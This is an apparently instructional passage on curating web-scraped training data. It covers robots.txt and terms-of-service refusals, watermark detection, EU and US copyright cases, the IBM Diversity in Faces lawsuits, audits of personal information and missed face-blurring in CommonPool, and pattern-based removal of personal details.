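A copyright notice alone is not a refusal. A photographer who chooses CC BY keeps the copyright and may write "© Jane Doe" next to the licence, so a team that discards every picture with a © sign will discard some that it is allowed to use. However, Lee and colleagues explain that a notice makes it harder for someone accused of infringement to argue that they didn't know the work was protected.

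A robots.txt file needs more careful reading, because its rules are addressed to programs by name. Suppose the clinic that published the photograph of the nurse has this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The file blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from the whole site. Any program without a group of its own follows the first group, marked with an asterisk, and may fetch everything outside the staff folder. A doctoral student's download script could therefore fetch the nurse's picture without breaking a rule, although the clinic has plainly tried to keep its pages out of AI training. A team that wants to follow the owner's wishes should treat a full block on any AI crawler as a refusal that also covers its own program.

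The channels often disagree because different people control them. A lawyer may have written the terms years ago to stop competitors from copying prices, a web administrator may have added the crawler rules more recently, and the photographer may have set the copyright field when buying the camera. Lee and colleagues note that an earlier Data Provenance Initiative study of text datasets found terms of service that contradicted robots.txt files.

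### Why the image's address leads to the wrong website

The refusal may also be on a site that the dataset doesn't mention. A clinic's page is on its own site, but the picture on it may come from a content delivery network, at an address belonging to Amazon or another large provider. Since a URL table keeps only that address, anyone who looks up its terms will find the provider's, which cover the provider's service and not whether the clinic allows the picture to be used.

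Lee and colleagues sorted by type the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in their sample of CommonPool. Content delivery networks supplied 27.1% of the images from these domains, and website hosting services supplied another 18.6%. For 46.9% of the images, the domain's terms either did not mention a licence or came from a company with no say over the content.

A team could search Common Crawl's archive again for the pages that linked to each picture, but this is a lot of work for millions of items. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators keep the page address from the start, which is much easier.

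### Notices, terms and crawler rules in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues studied two of CommonPool's smaller versions, with 12.8 million and 128 million items, and kept only the items with English captions. Of these, 4.8 million and 47.7 million images, respectively, were still online. They searched the captions for copyright notices, used text recognition software to search for notices in the images, and checked whether the EXIF copyright field was empty.

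| Where the notice was | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 (0.22%) | 98,555 (0.21%) |
| Text in the picture | 4,307 (0.09%) | 38,697 (0.08%) |
| EXIF copyright field | 108,951 (2.27%) | 1.09 million (2.28%) |
| At least one of these | 123,096 (2.56%) | 1.22 million (2.55%) |

The full CommonPool is 100 times as large as the 128-million version, so an estimated 122 million of its English items carry a notice. The three searches found almost entirely different images. In the smaller sample, they returned 123,843 hits in total, only 747 more than the number of distinct images, so a team that runs only one search will miss nearly all the images the other two would find.

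The 122 million are not all refusals, because the search patterns also matched the names of the six Creative Commons licences, which grant permission, and any text in the EXIF field counted. But the search could not detect notices at the foot of the page where the picture appeared, which is where most websites put them.

Two people read the terms of service of the 50 largest domains, which supplied 2.1 million images, or about 45% of the smaller sample. Of these images, 57.1% came from domains whose terms forbid scraping but don't mention AI, and 3.2% from domains that forbid both scraping and AI use. Sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use supplied 33.4%, which overlaps with the other two groups. The headline figure of 60% therefore describes only the largest domains, and amounts to roughly 27% of that sample. Nobody read the terms for the rest. For some of the 60%,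 the terms may be those of hosting companies.

The robots.txt results cover 1.13 million images whose hosts returned a usable file in 2025. The table shows some of the programs that these files name most often.

| Program | Images whose host has a rule for it | Share of these with the whole site closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| Any program without its own rule (*) | 475,139 | 3.9% |
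| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| Google's image search crawler | 224,268 | 0% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | 100% |

The percentages are inflated because administrators rarely name an AI crawler in order to welcome it. Even so, 48% of all 1.13 million images were on hosts that blocked GPTBot completely. A few large hosts probably account for much of this share. Exactly 39,274 images are listed as "partly closed" for each of four crawlers, which suggests that one host or a small group supplied all of them.

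Lee and colleagues point out that people who download CommonPool don't normally identify their software as an AI crawler, so the asterisk rule applies to them. That rule closes the whole site for only 3.9% of the images it covers. These people can therefore download images from sites that refused OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Finding watermarks: a worked example

A watermark is a mark across or in the corner of a picture, such as an agency's name in half-transparent letters. Lee and colleagues labelled 955 random CommonPool images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11% (95% confidence interval 9% to 13%).

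Nobody can label billions of images by hand, so the researchers tested four detectors on the same 955 images. YOLOv8, an object detector trained on watermarks, found 51.88% of the watermarked images (its recall), and 42.63% of the images it flagged really had a watermark (its precision).

1. It found 51.88% of the 106 watermarked images, which is 55, and missed the other 51.
2. Those 55 were 42.63% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 129 images.
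3. The remaining 74 flagged images were clean.
4. A team that deletes all flagged images keeps 826, of which 51, or about 6%, still have a watermark.

Filtering therefore cut the share of watermarked images from 11% to 6% and cost 74 good pictures. In a dataset of a million images, the same error rates would throw away about 77,000 clean pictures and keep about 53,000 watermarked ones. The same arithmetic for all four detectors gives these results:

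| Detector | Images flagged | Flagged but clean | Watermarks missed | Watermarked share of the images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 129 | 74 | 51 | 6.2% |
| MobileViTv2 | 717 | 638 | 27 | 11.3% |
| RolmOCR | 124 | 61 | 43 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 190 | 112 | 28 | 3.7% |

MobileViTv2, a small image classifier that the researchers trained themselves, discarded three quarters of the images and left the rest no cleaner. Gemma 3, a general model that answers questions about pictures, did best at cleaning, though it discarded 13% of the clean images. Accuracy, which papers often report, doesn't measure how many clean images a model discards or how clean the remaining ones are. YOLOv8 was right about 86.9% of the images, but a program that always answered "no watermark" would have been right about 88.9%.

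On a standard test set, half of it watermarked, YOLOv8 had a precision of 97% and a recall of 96%. Even with the same error rates, precision falls when watermarks are rarer, because there are more clean pictures to flag by mistake. This effect alone would have lowered YOLOv8's precision to about 83% on the CommonPool images, so most of the drop has another cause. Lee and colleagues found that the detectors tended to mistake any text in a picture for a watermark, and web images often contain shop signs, slogans and product labels.

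Curators sometimes supply a watermark score with their dataset, as LAION-5B's did. Lee and colleagues labelled 1,308 LAION-5B images and found 176 with watermarks. Flagging images at the usual threshold of 0.5 caught 51% of the watermarked images, and 34% of the flagged images had watermarks. Removing the flagged images would reduce the share with watermarks only from 13% to about 8%.

A small team can run a watermark detector on its images and then look at the flagged ones. A large team will probably have to delete all the flagged images. Either way, someone should label a few hundred of the remaining images by hand, so that the paper can report roughly how many still have watermarks.

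### Refusals that came after the archive

CommonPool's archived pages date from 2014 to 2022. OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so no website could have refused it by name before then. Many owners first thought about AI training after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, by which time their pages were already in the archive.

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative, followed the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 websites behind three large text datasets. Within about a year, sites had fully closed at least 5% of all the text in C4, one of these datasets, to AI crawlers, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. When terms of service are also counted, 45% of C4 had some restriction on crawling. Lee and colleagues' figures from a year later point the same way, but they cover image hosts and use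 a different base, so the two studies cannot show a trend.

Each new user of a URL table visits the listed sites again. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet 313,920 images in the 2025 sample were on hosts that barred its crawler completely. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That seems likely for many of them, but Common Crawl visited the pages and not the image hosts, so some of these rules may have existed all along without keeping a page out of the archive. In both cases, people who download the images still visit sites that have refused.

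Website owners may soon have a simpler way to refuse. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that the three companies said on 30 October 2026 that they would treat one robots.txt group, `__usage_ai-training`, as a site's preference on training. The idea comes from a draft that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Site owners use the ordinary Allow and Disallow lines under the new name. An asterisk rule never counts, so the clinic's file above blocks two AI crawlers but contains no refusal under the new signal.

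None of the three companies had implemented the signal when they announced it. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will adopt the signal voluntarily "in the coming months" and keep its existing crawler controls. Meanwhile, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating the page tags NoArchive and NoCache as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. The new signal covers only how companies use content, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, so a site that wants to keep crawlers out altogether still needs its old rules.

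### Running the check

1. Recover the address of the page as well as that of the file. If only the file's address is available, record that the check could not cover the publisher's terms.
2. On the day of the download, save the robots.txt files of the page's site and of the image's host. Look for the asterisk rule, for rules naming AI crawlers and for the new training group.
3. Read the terms of the sites that supply the most items. In CommonPool, 50 domains supplied 45% of the English sample, so a few days of reading go a long way.
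4. Search captions, text in pictures and EXIF fields for notices. Read a sample of the matches, because some will be open licences.
5. Run a watermark detector and measure what it leaves behind.
6. Look up the items in any opt-out registry that covers them. A registry that lists addresses will not catch copies of the same picture elsewhere.
7. Remove an item if any channel contains a refusal of scraping or AI use, and store the channel and date in the provenance record.
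8. Repeat the check before each new release or large training run.

Step 7 is cautious, and some teams may lawfully keep items it removes. A paper can then state, for example, that the team "removed images whose hosts barred AI crawlers on 1 December 2026", which readers can understand and partly verify.

### When a refusal has legal force in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends (cited in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

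Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, if they have lawful access to the works. Owners cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid such mining are unenforceable. Research organisations are typically universities or non-profit institutes. The definition excludes any organisation in which a company has decisive influence and gets preferential access to the results.

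Article 4 applies to everyone else. It covers lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, and for online content that reservation should be machine-readable. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* adds that the copies must be used only for mining.

Under these rules, a doctoral student at a Dutch university may copy the nurse's picture for research despite the clinic's robots.txt file, but a start-up in the same city may not if the file counts as a valid reservation. Neither article lets either of them publish the copies, so the articles do not cover a dataset that distributes the pictures themselves. The articles also concern only copyright and do not change the nurse's rights over personal data.

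Courts have begun to apply these exceptions to AI datasets. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled on a photographer's claim against LAION, the non-profit association behind LAION-5B. The law firm Revera reports that the court applied the research exception because LAION had compiled the dataset through text and data mining for non-commercial scientific purposes. According to Revera, the court did not decide whether Article 4 applied. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, holding that a reservation in ordinary language in a website's terms was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION had copied the photographer's picture.

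A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics, and refused to apply Article 4. The law professor Guido Westkamp criticises the judgment for focusing on whether the model had memorised the texts and neglecting the wider interests at stake (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models*, 2026).

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, may settle the question in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to write the chatbot's answers. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, who proposes a ruling to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his view that the text and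 data mining exception generally permits the use of protected works to train language models.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes the limits that Szpunar set. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must respect reservations, which owners can validly make through robots.txt or Google-Extended, the name that Google provides for refusing AI training. Even a reservation in the terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A sentence that LAION could ignore in 2021 may therefore bind a developer today, because language models now read terms of service easily.

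The opinion does not bind the judges, who are deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment. Its part on training is also weaker than its part on chatbots. Szpunar regards the training questions as hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and he calls some of his views on such matters provisional. As of December 2026, a company that trains in the EU can reasonably rely on Article 4 if it honours machine-readable refusals and keeps dated evidence of this.

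### When a refusal matters in the United States

American copyright law has no opt-out for owners. Courts decide case by case whether an unlicensed use is fair, weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Whether a site has a robots.txt rule against crawling doesn't settle the question.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes two June 2025 decisions that depended on their facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted the training as fair use but not the keeping of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had not shown that training harmed the market for their books. A May 2025 Copyright Office report likewise concluded that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not.

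The first appeals court to consider whether AI training is fair use ruled against the developer. The Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. Ross had used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a competing search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court held that copyright protected 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court decisions, and that training a rival system on them was not fair use.

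The reach of the ruling is uncertain. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for an association of copyright owners, predicts that the ruling's reasoning will hurt the developers of chatbots and image generators. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) presents the ruling as a general rule against unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which is too broad a reading to plan a project around.

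Refusals can still matter in an American lawsuit for other reasons. Developers who ignore a copyright notice will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the copyright. Terms of service may form a contract, though whether they bind the owner of a program that never clicked "I agree" is often disputed. Breaking through a paywall or other technical barrier can be unlawful even if the training is fair use.

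### Is silence permission?

Supporters of opt-out point to the size of the datasets. If somebody spent one minute asking permission for each of CommonPool's 12.8 billion items, the job would take more than 24,000 years. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) adds the economic argument that if every owner must agree in advance, each has a veto, and a resource that would benefit everyone goes unused. Biga also argues that copyright still protects owners when a model's output copies their work, and that changing the EU's rules now would penalise developers who invested on the basis of the current ones.

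Biga estimates that by 2035 opt-out would preserve €942 billion in additional economic output for the EU, compared with a system that required prior consent. The estimate assumes that requiring consent would slow AI development substantially, which is the point in dispute, and Meta paid for the research. The argument about the cost of asking is stronger. It shows that nobody could build CommonPool by asking first, but not that the owners agreed.

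Westkamp offers a different defence, based on implied consent. On this view, the public finds AI useful and expects it to remain available, so the law could infer that people accept its use of their work. This is a large inference to draw about someone who posted a picture in 2014 and had never heard of image generators.

Lee and colleagues favour opt-in, in which an owner's work stays out until the owner agrees. They object that opt-out services, such as the one run by the company Spawning, do nothing for the many owners who don't know that their work is being scraped. The evidence from CommonPool supports them, because opt-out is fair only if refusing is easy and someone notices the refusal. Owners refuse through channels that hardly overlap, the four detectors missed between a quarter and a half of the watermarks, and a photographer whose work is on somebody else's website cannot edit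 that site's robots.txt file.

An opt-out may be easy to use but unavailable to the people whose content is collected. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 93,695 records from a program that extracts information from web pages. The program reported its users' activity by default, and users could switch this off with a single setting. The records also contain text from the pages, which came from 8,155 websites, many of them run by booksellers and academic publishers. The site owners were not the program's users, so the setting gave them no way to refuse.

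Refusing permission can also put an owner at a disadvantage. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, asks whether the weaker side has a means of refusing that works, and argues that no competition authority has found publishers able to bargain with Google as Szpunar's opinion assumes. For example, Rijo reports that Google's version of the new robots.txt signal will also keep a site's pages out of the live search results on which Gemini bases its answers, so a newspaper that refuses training may lose readers who would have found it through the chatbot.

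## Finding and protecting the people in the data

The refusals in the previous section came from people who own pictures or run websites. Someone who only appears in a photograph can't edit the website's robots.txt file and may not know that the picture is online. An open licence doesn't solve this, because photographers can license only their own rights. IBM's 2019 face dataset is the best-known case of a company relying on such licences anyway.

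### IBM's million faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements of about a million faces, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. Raicu recounts in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* that commercial systems had misjudged the gender of up to 7% of lighter-skinned women but up to 35% of darker-skinned women.

The photographs in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset came from a collection of about 100 million Flickr pictures that Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, published in 2014. According to *IBM Diversity in Faces* (Harvey, 2021), IBM's researchers downloaded only pictures with a Creative Commons licence. This filter did not protect the people shown, and may have worked against them, because people often put such licences on private snapshots. "Party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in Harvey's sample. IBM's software located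 68 points on each face and calculated distances, proportions, symmetry and skin colour.

Many photographers learned of this only when NBC News reported it in March 2019. One of them, Jessamyn West, had 15 pictures in the set. In Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), she worried less about those pictures than about "mission creep", in which people give permission in one setting and find it used for something entirely different. IBM replied that the dataset was for research and available only to verified researchers, and that photographers and subjects could opt out.

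Opting out was hard in practice. Raicu reports that photographers had to e-mail links to the pictures they wanted removed, but had no easy way to learn which pictures were included. IBM would not remove a picture from copies it had already shared, and about 250 organisations had asked for access. Harvey's Exposing.ai project later made part of the dataset searchable by Flickr username. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023), a study of 125 computer vision datasets, notes that such tools can often match only usernames. A username search helps the person who uploaded a wedding picture, but not the guests in it.

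The photographers objected to how IBM used their work, and a licence can at least partly address that complaint. Ryan Merkley, then president of Creative Commons, pointed out that fair use can allow such copying whatever the licence. The organisation later added that anyone who distributes licensed works in a dataset must respect the licence conditions, including credit. Harvey found no public credit for any of the photographers. But properly crediting every photographer would not have supplied the consent of the people pictured. Andrews and colleagues call the mistaken belief that it would the "Creative Commons loophole".

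### What followed in court

Steven Vance, an Illinois resident, sued IBM in January 2020. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

Vance had both uploaded photos and appeared in them. *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020) alleges that IBM's dataset included 61 of his photos, one of which showed him with two family members and had been uploaded in 2008. He said he would never have agreed to a scan of his face. Even if Vance's licence had counted as his own consent, it could not have counted as consent from his relatives.

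IBM argued that the Illinois law excludes photographs and information derived from them. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed, according to Law Street Media's *Court Denies Most of IBM’s Motion to Dismiss in Biometric Data Suit*. The parties later agreed to end the case, as did the parties to a similar suit against FaceFirst, a face recognition company.

Vance and another plaintiff, Tim Janecyk, also sued companies that had obtained the dataset from IBM. Microsoft won *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, and Amazon won a parallel case. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that both courts found that the companies' conduct had too little connection to Illinois and that neither company had used the dataset to improve its own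 face recognition. The same judge has ruled both ways in the Google case. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Privacy Class Action Over Use of IBM Photo Database* (2024) reports a win for Google in March 2024, whereas MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over Alleged Faceprint Database* reports a ruling that the claims could proceed.

The IBM case ended without a final ruling on whether the company had needed consent. A team that measures faces in openly licensed photographs should still take the early ruling seriously, because the judge saw no reason to exempt measurements taken from photographs. The companies that won did so largely because of where they had acted and because they had not used the data.

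### What an audit of CommonPool found

Unlike IBM, most curators of web data do not set out to collect faces, but they collect personal information anyway. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion items, to see what kinds of personal information it contained.

The researchers ran text recognition software on every image. They then searched the captions and the recognised text with keywords and with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines fixed patterns with a model that recognises names. They checked the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm. This check was essential because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers.

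| Searched for | Confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|
| Identity and payment documents | Credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers, birth certificates |
| Job applications | 168 résumés and cover letters of people whom the researchers could also find online |
| Captions that give a full name with a sensitive fact | 81 with race or ethnicity, 42 with religion, 22 with sexual orientation |
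| Children | Birth certificates, a passport, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital with the child's full name and condition |
| Location data inside image files | Exact coordinates in 28.6% of the location tags the researchers re-extracted; about 6% of those files also had a full name |

Some of these people had published the information themselves, but for another purpose. One high-school student had sent a news site a photograph from a queer event for an article about it. In another case, Hong and colleagues traced a document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

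The researchers estimated how many real people's résumés are in CommonPool from a hand count in a sample of one thousandth of the dataset. Their keywords matched 3,770 items, of which 3,634 still had a working image. They discarded everything illegible, fake or irrelevant, which left 805. They then searched for each person on LinkedIn and in the news, and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168, so the best estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for chance. The often-quoted figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

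Most of these documents contained a phone number, an e-mail address and a physical address. Some also mentioned a disability, a criminal record, a child's date of birth or the contact details of a referee, who had probably never seen the upload. The most common sources were the image servers of Bing and Pinterest, which often hold copies of pictures first posted elsewhere.

### How many images must a person look at?

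Whether a team can avoid this work by checking a random sample of its images depends on how rare the problem is.

If 136,000 of 12.8 billion images are résumés, the share is p = 0.0000106, or about one in 94,000. The chance that a random sample of n images contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 images this is about 90%, so a reviewer who checks that many has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing a résumé. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which gives n ≈ 282,000. Checking that many images at five seconds each would take almost 400 hours.

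If a reviewer finds no images of a given kind, such as identity documents, in n random images, their share of the full dataset could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 images the limit is 0.03%, or 3.8 million images in CommonPool. A paper that reports "we inspected 10,000 images and found no identity documents" should give that limit too.

Hand checks work well for common problems. Almost 1% of CommonPool images contain an unblurred face, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 85 of them. Rare problems, such as résumés, matter less in small datasets, because a collection of 100,000 images drawn the same way would contain about one résumé.

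For rare items, a team should narrow the data with a keyword search before reviewing it by hand. Hong and colleagues' keywords raised the density of confirmed résumés from one in 76,000 items to one in 22 images, and a few people can review the matches in days. Reviewers don't see what the keywords miss, but the team can test for this by adding a few hundred specimen documents to the data, in several languages and image qualities, and counting how many the search recovers.

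The 136,000 figure is a minimum for that reason and several others. The keywords were in English, text recognition fails on poor images, and 21.4% of the links no longer worked. Requiring an online match also excluded 637 of the 805 documents that looked genuine, including those of anyone with a private profile. Multiplying all 805 by a thousand gives roughly 800,000 images, though some may be invented examples that looked real.

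### Faces that the blurring missed

CommonPool's download script blurs the faces that a detector called SCRFD finds. In tests by CommonPool's makers, SCRFD had a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53%. At those rates, in a set of pictures with 1,000 real faces, it would find about 905, miss about 95, and wrongly mark about 288 other places as faces.

Recall matters more than precision for privacy. Blurring a cartoon or a patch of wallpaper by mistake does little harm, and models trained with the blurring on did about as well as those trained without it. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, had a recall of 93.75%, so it would have missed about 63 faces in 1,000. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the makers chose SCRFD because it was fast and free.

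To measure how often SCRFD missed a face, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random CommonPool images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face where SCRFD had found none, and the researchers looked at all of these images.

| What the 1,445 images showed | Images |
|---|---|
| Real human faces | 854 |
| Drawings and cartoons | 357 |
| No face | 234 |

In the sample, 0.854% of the images had a human face and no blurring. That corresponds to about 109 million images in the full dataset, with a range of 100 to 119 million. This is also a lower bound, because it excludes images whose faces both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD blurred some people but overlooked others. Rekognition counted more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 images, and the 1,445 with no blurring made up only about half of them.

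The number overstates the harm in one respect, because most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square, and few people could recognise anyone at that size. But many were clear portraits. Of the 854 images, 155 also revealed a location, 52 revealed a name, and 48 showed a child plainly under 13. The faces SCRFD missed were darker and smaller on average than those it caught, and Rekognition's age estimates for them were lower. Hong and colleagues caution that such measurements come from a detector that has its own biases.

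Users can also switch the blurring off. The table lists the coordinates of every face that SCRFD found, so a program that can blur those rectangles can also cut them out and save them as a collection of faces. A curator who releases only image addresses can't avoid this risk entirely, because without the coordinates each user would have to run a face detector before blurring, and many would not bother. A curator who distributes the files can blur the faces first and keep the coordinates private.

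Blurring a person's face, even perfectly, may not make them anonymous, because the caption may name them. Andrews and colleagues also cite experiments in which software recognised people with hidden faces from the rest of their bodies at rates above chance. They warn that running a face detector may itself raise legal problems in Illinois if the software maps points on the face.

A team with its own copies of the images can go further than CommonPool did:

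1. Copy any copyright notice and photographer's name from the image file into the provenance record, so that the team can still give credit, then delete the file's other hidden data, especially its coordinates.
2. Run two face detectors and blur whatever either of them finds. In the test above, Rekognition would have caught all 854 images that SCRFD missed.
3. Search captions and recognised text for words such as "passport", "résumé" and "date of birth", in every language the data contain.
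4. Delete documents completely. Blurring the portrait on a passport leaves the number.
5. Look at a random sample of what remains, and publish the rate of missed faces with the size of the sample.

Checkers will see private material, so the team should limit their number. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server, published only totals and disguised examples, and confirmed that nobody could find the originals by searching for the published wording.

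### Removing personal details from text

The standard method for text is pattern matching. An e-mail address is a run of permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain. A North American phone number has ten digits in a few usual arrangements. An IP address, which identifies a device on the internet, is usually four numbers separated by dots. A script searches for these patterns and replaces each match with a placeholder, so the sentence still makes sense.

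Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested how well pattern matching finds personal information. They improved the best existing patterns and added rules, for example to reject phone numbers with impossible area codes. They ran these on the Pile, a training corpus of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many were real.

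| Type | Strings flagged | Estimated real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same with the prefix +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Phone numbers are difficult to detect because many other things have ten digits. One false match was 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer variable can hold, which begins with the Dallas area code 214. Almost everything the older patterns flagged as a phone number was something else. These false matches damage the text but expose nobody. Missing a real number matters more, but Subramani and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, because they checked only what the software had flagged.

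They did show why removal matters. They gave Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each of the 483 details they had confirmed as real. It completed 13.6% of the details exactly, including almost 20% of the e-mail addresses. The smallest model they tried, with 160 million parameters, still completed 2.7%. This test favours extraction, because an outsider would need to know or guess the preceding text. With only ten tokens of that text, the model's answers scored 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (exact match).

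Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching cannot find them unless they are listed in advance. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four ways of removing personal details from résumés before sending them to a language model. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the details but missed every unlisted name. The other three methods, Presidio and two hybrids, caught all the details by adding a model that recognises names. The fastest of the three took a median of 13.48 milliseconds per text.

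Perfect scores on a few résumés probably won't carry over to the web, where names turn up in poems, chat logs and lists of football results. The researchers want to test longer texts and texts from outside the United States. Subramani and colleagues consider name-recognising models too slow for a training corpus. At 13.48 milliseconds per text, one processor would need about 156 days to check a billion short texts, but a thousand processors would need less than four hours. Computing time is therefore a weak reason for a large company not to use these models, although a university group may not have the machines.

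Text can also identify its writer after names are deleted. Suppose a forum post reads, "I was the only midwife on the island until my twins were born in 1998, and then the court case finished my marriage." It contains no name, phone number or address, yet every neighbour would know who wrote it. Each fact is harmless on its own, but together they identify the writer. Software that looks for one kind of detail at a time will miss this. Hong and colleagues repeat other researchers' warning that such tools create "a false sense of privacy".

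Removing personal details piecemeal can also lead a model to reveal others. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) extracted e-mail addresses from a model, deleted them from its training data and trained it again. The new model produced other addresses that the first had not. Comparison with five further models trained on the original data indicated that the deletions, rather than random variation, were responsible. The paper suggests that the first model may have already come close to memorising the new addresses. It is therefore better to remove a whole category of personal details before training than to wait and remove only those that someone has extracted.

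A team can describe its text accurately by saying what it removed and how, as in "we replaced strings matching patterns for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses; we did not remove names". Pattern matching does not justify the much broader statement "we removed personal information". For forums about illness, divorce or crime, leaving out the whole source may be the only dependable way to protect people.

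### What "publicly available" means in data protection law

Curators often answer privacy complaints by pointing out that the information was already public. The legal strength of this answer depends on where the people and the company are. The table follows Hong and colleagues' account of the law in 2025 and Andrews and colleagues' reading of the Illinois act.

| Law | Who has to comply | Is public information covered? |
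|---|---|---|
| GDPR (European Union) | Anyone processing personal data through an EU establishment, or offering services to people in the EU or monitoring them; no minimum size | Yes |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | For-profit businesses with over $25 million in revenue, or that trade in many people's data | No, if it comes from government records or widely distributed media, or if the business reasonably believes that the person lawfully made it public |
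| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | Organisations, including many non-profits, that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or fewer if they earn enough from selling data | Mostly not, under a similar exclusion |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Private companies that collect scans of faces and other biometric identifiers | Yes, for scans made from public pictures |

Under the GDPR, a team that scrapes a public photograph of a recognisable person is processing personal data and needs a legal basis. Nobody has asked the people in a web-scraped dataset for consent, so a developer will usually claim a "legitimate interest" in training the model. The developer must then weigh that interest against those people's rights and reasonable expectations.

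Using sensitive facts about people, such as their health, religion or sexual orientation, needs a further justification. One is that the person "manifestly made public" the fact, but this does not cover facts published by a newspaper or a friend. Another is scientific research, if the law provides safeguards and the researchers need the data. The developer must also inform the people concerned. If contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort, the developer can publish a notice instead. LAION, for instance, published a notice with an e-mail address for requests.

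The American state laws, by contrast, do not cover information that meets their definition of "publicly available". Hong and colleagues argue that web-scraped datasets do not meet it. California and Oregon both require reasonable grounds to think that the person made the information public, but a crawler cannot distinguish a portrait posted by its subject from one posted by a former partner or a data thief. California also continues to protect posts meant for a restricted audience, and biometric data that a business collects without the person's knowledge. About 0.4% of the CommonPool sample came from one site that now prompts visitors to log in, and it is unknown whether it did so when the crawler visited.

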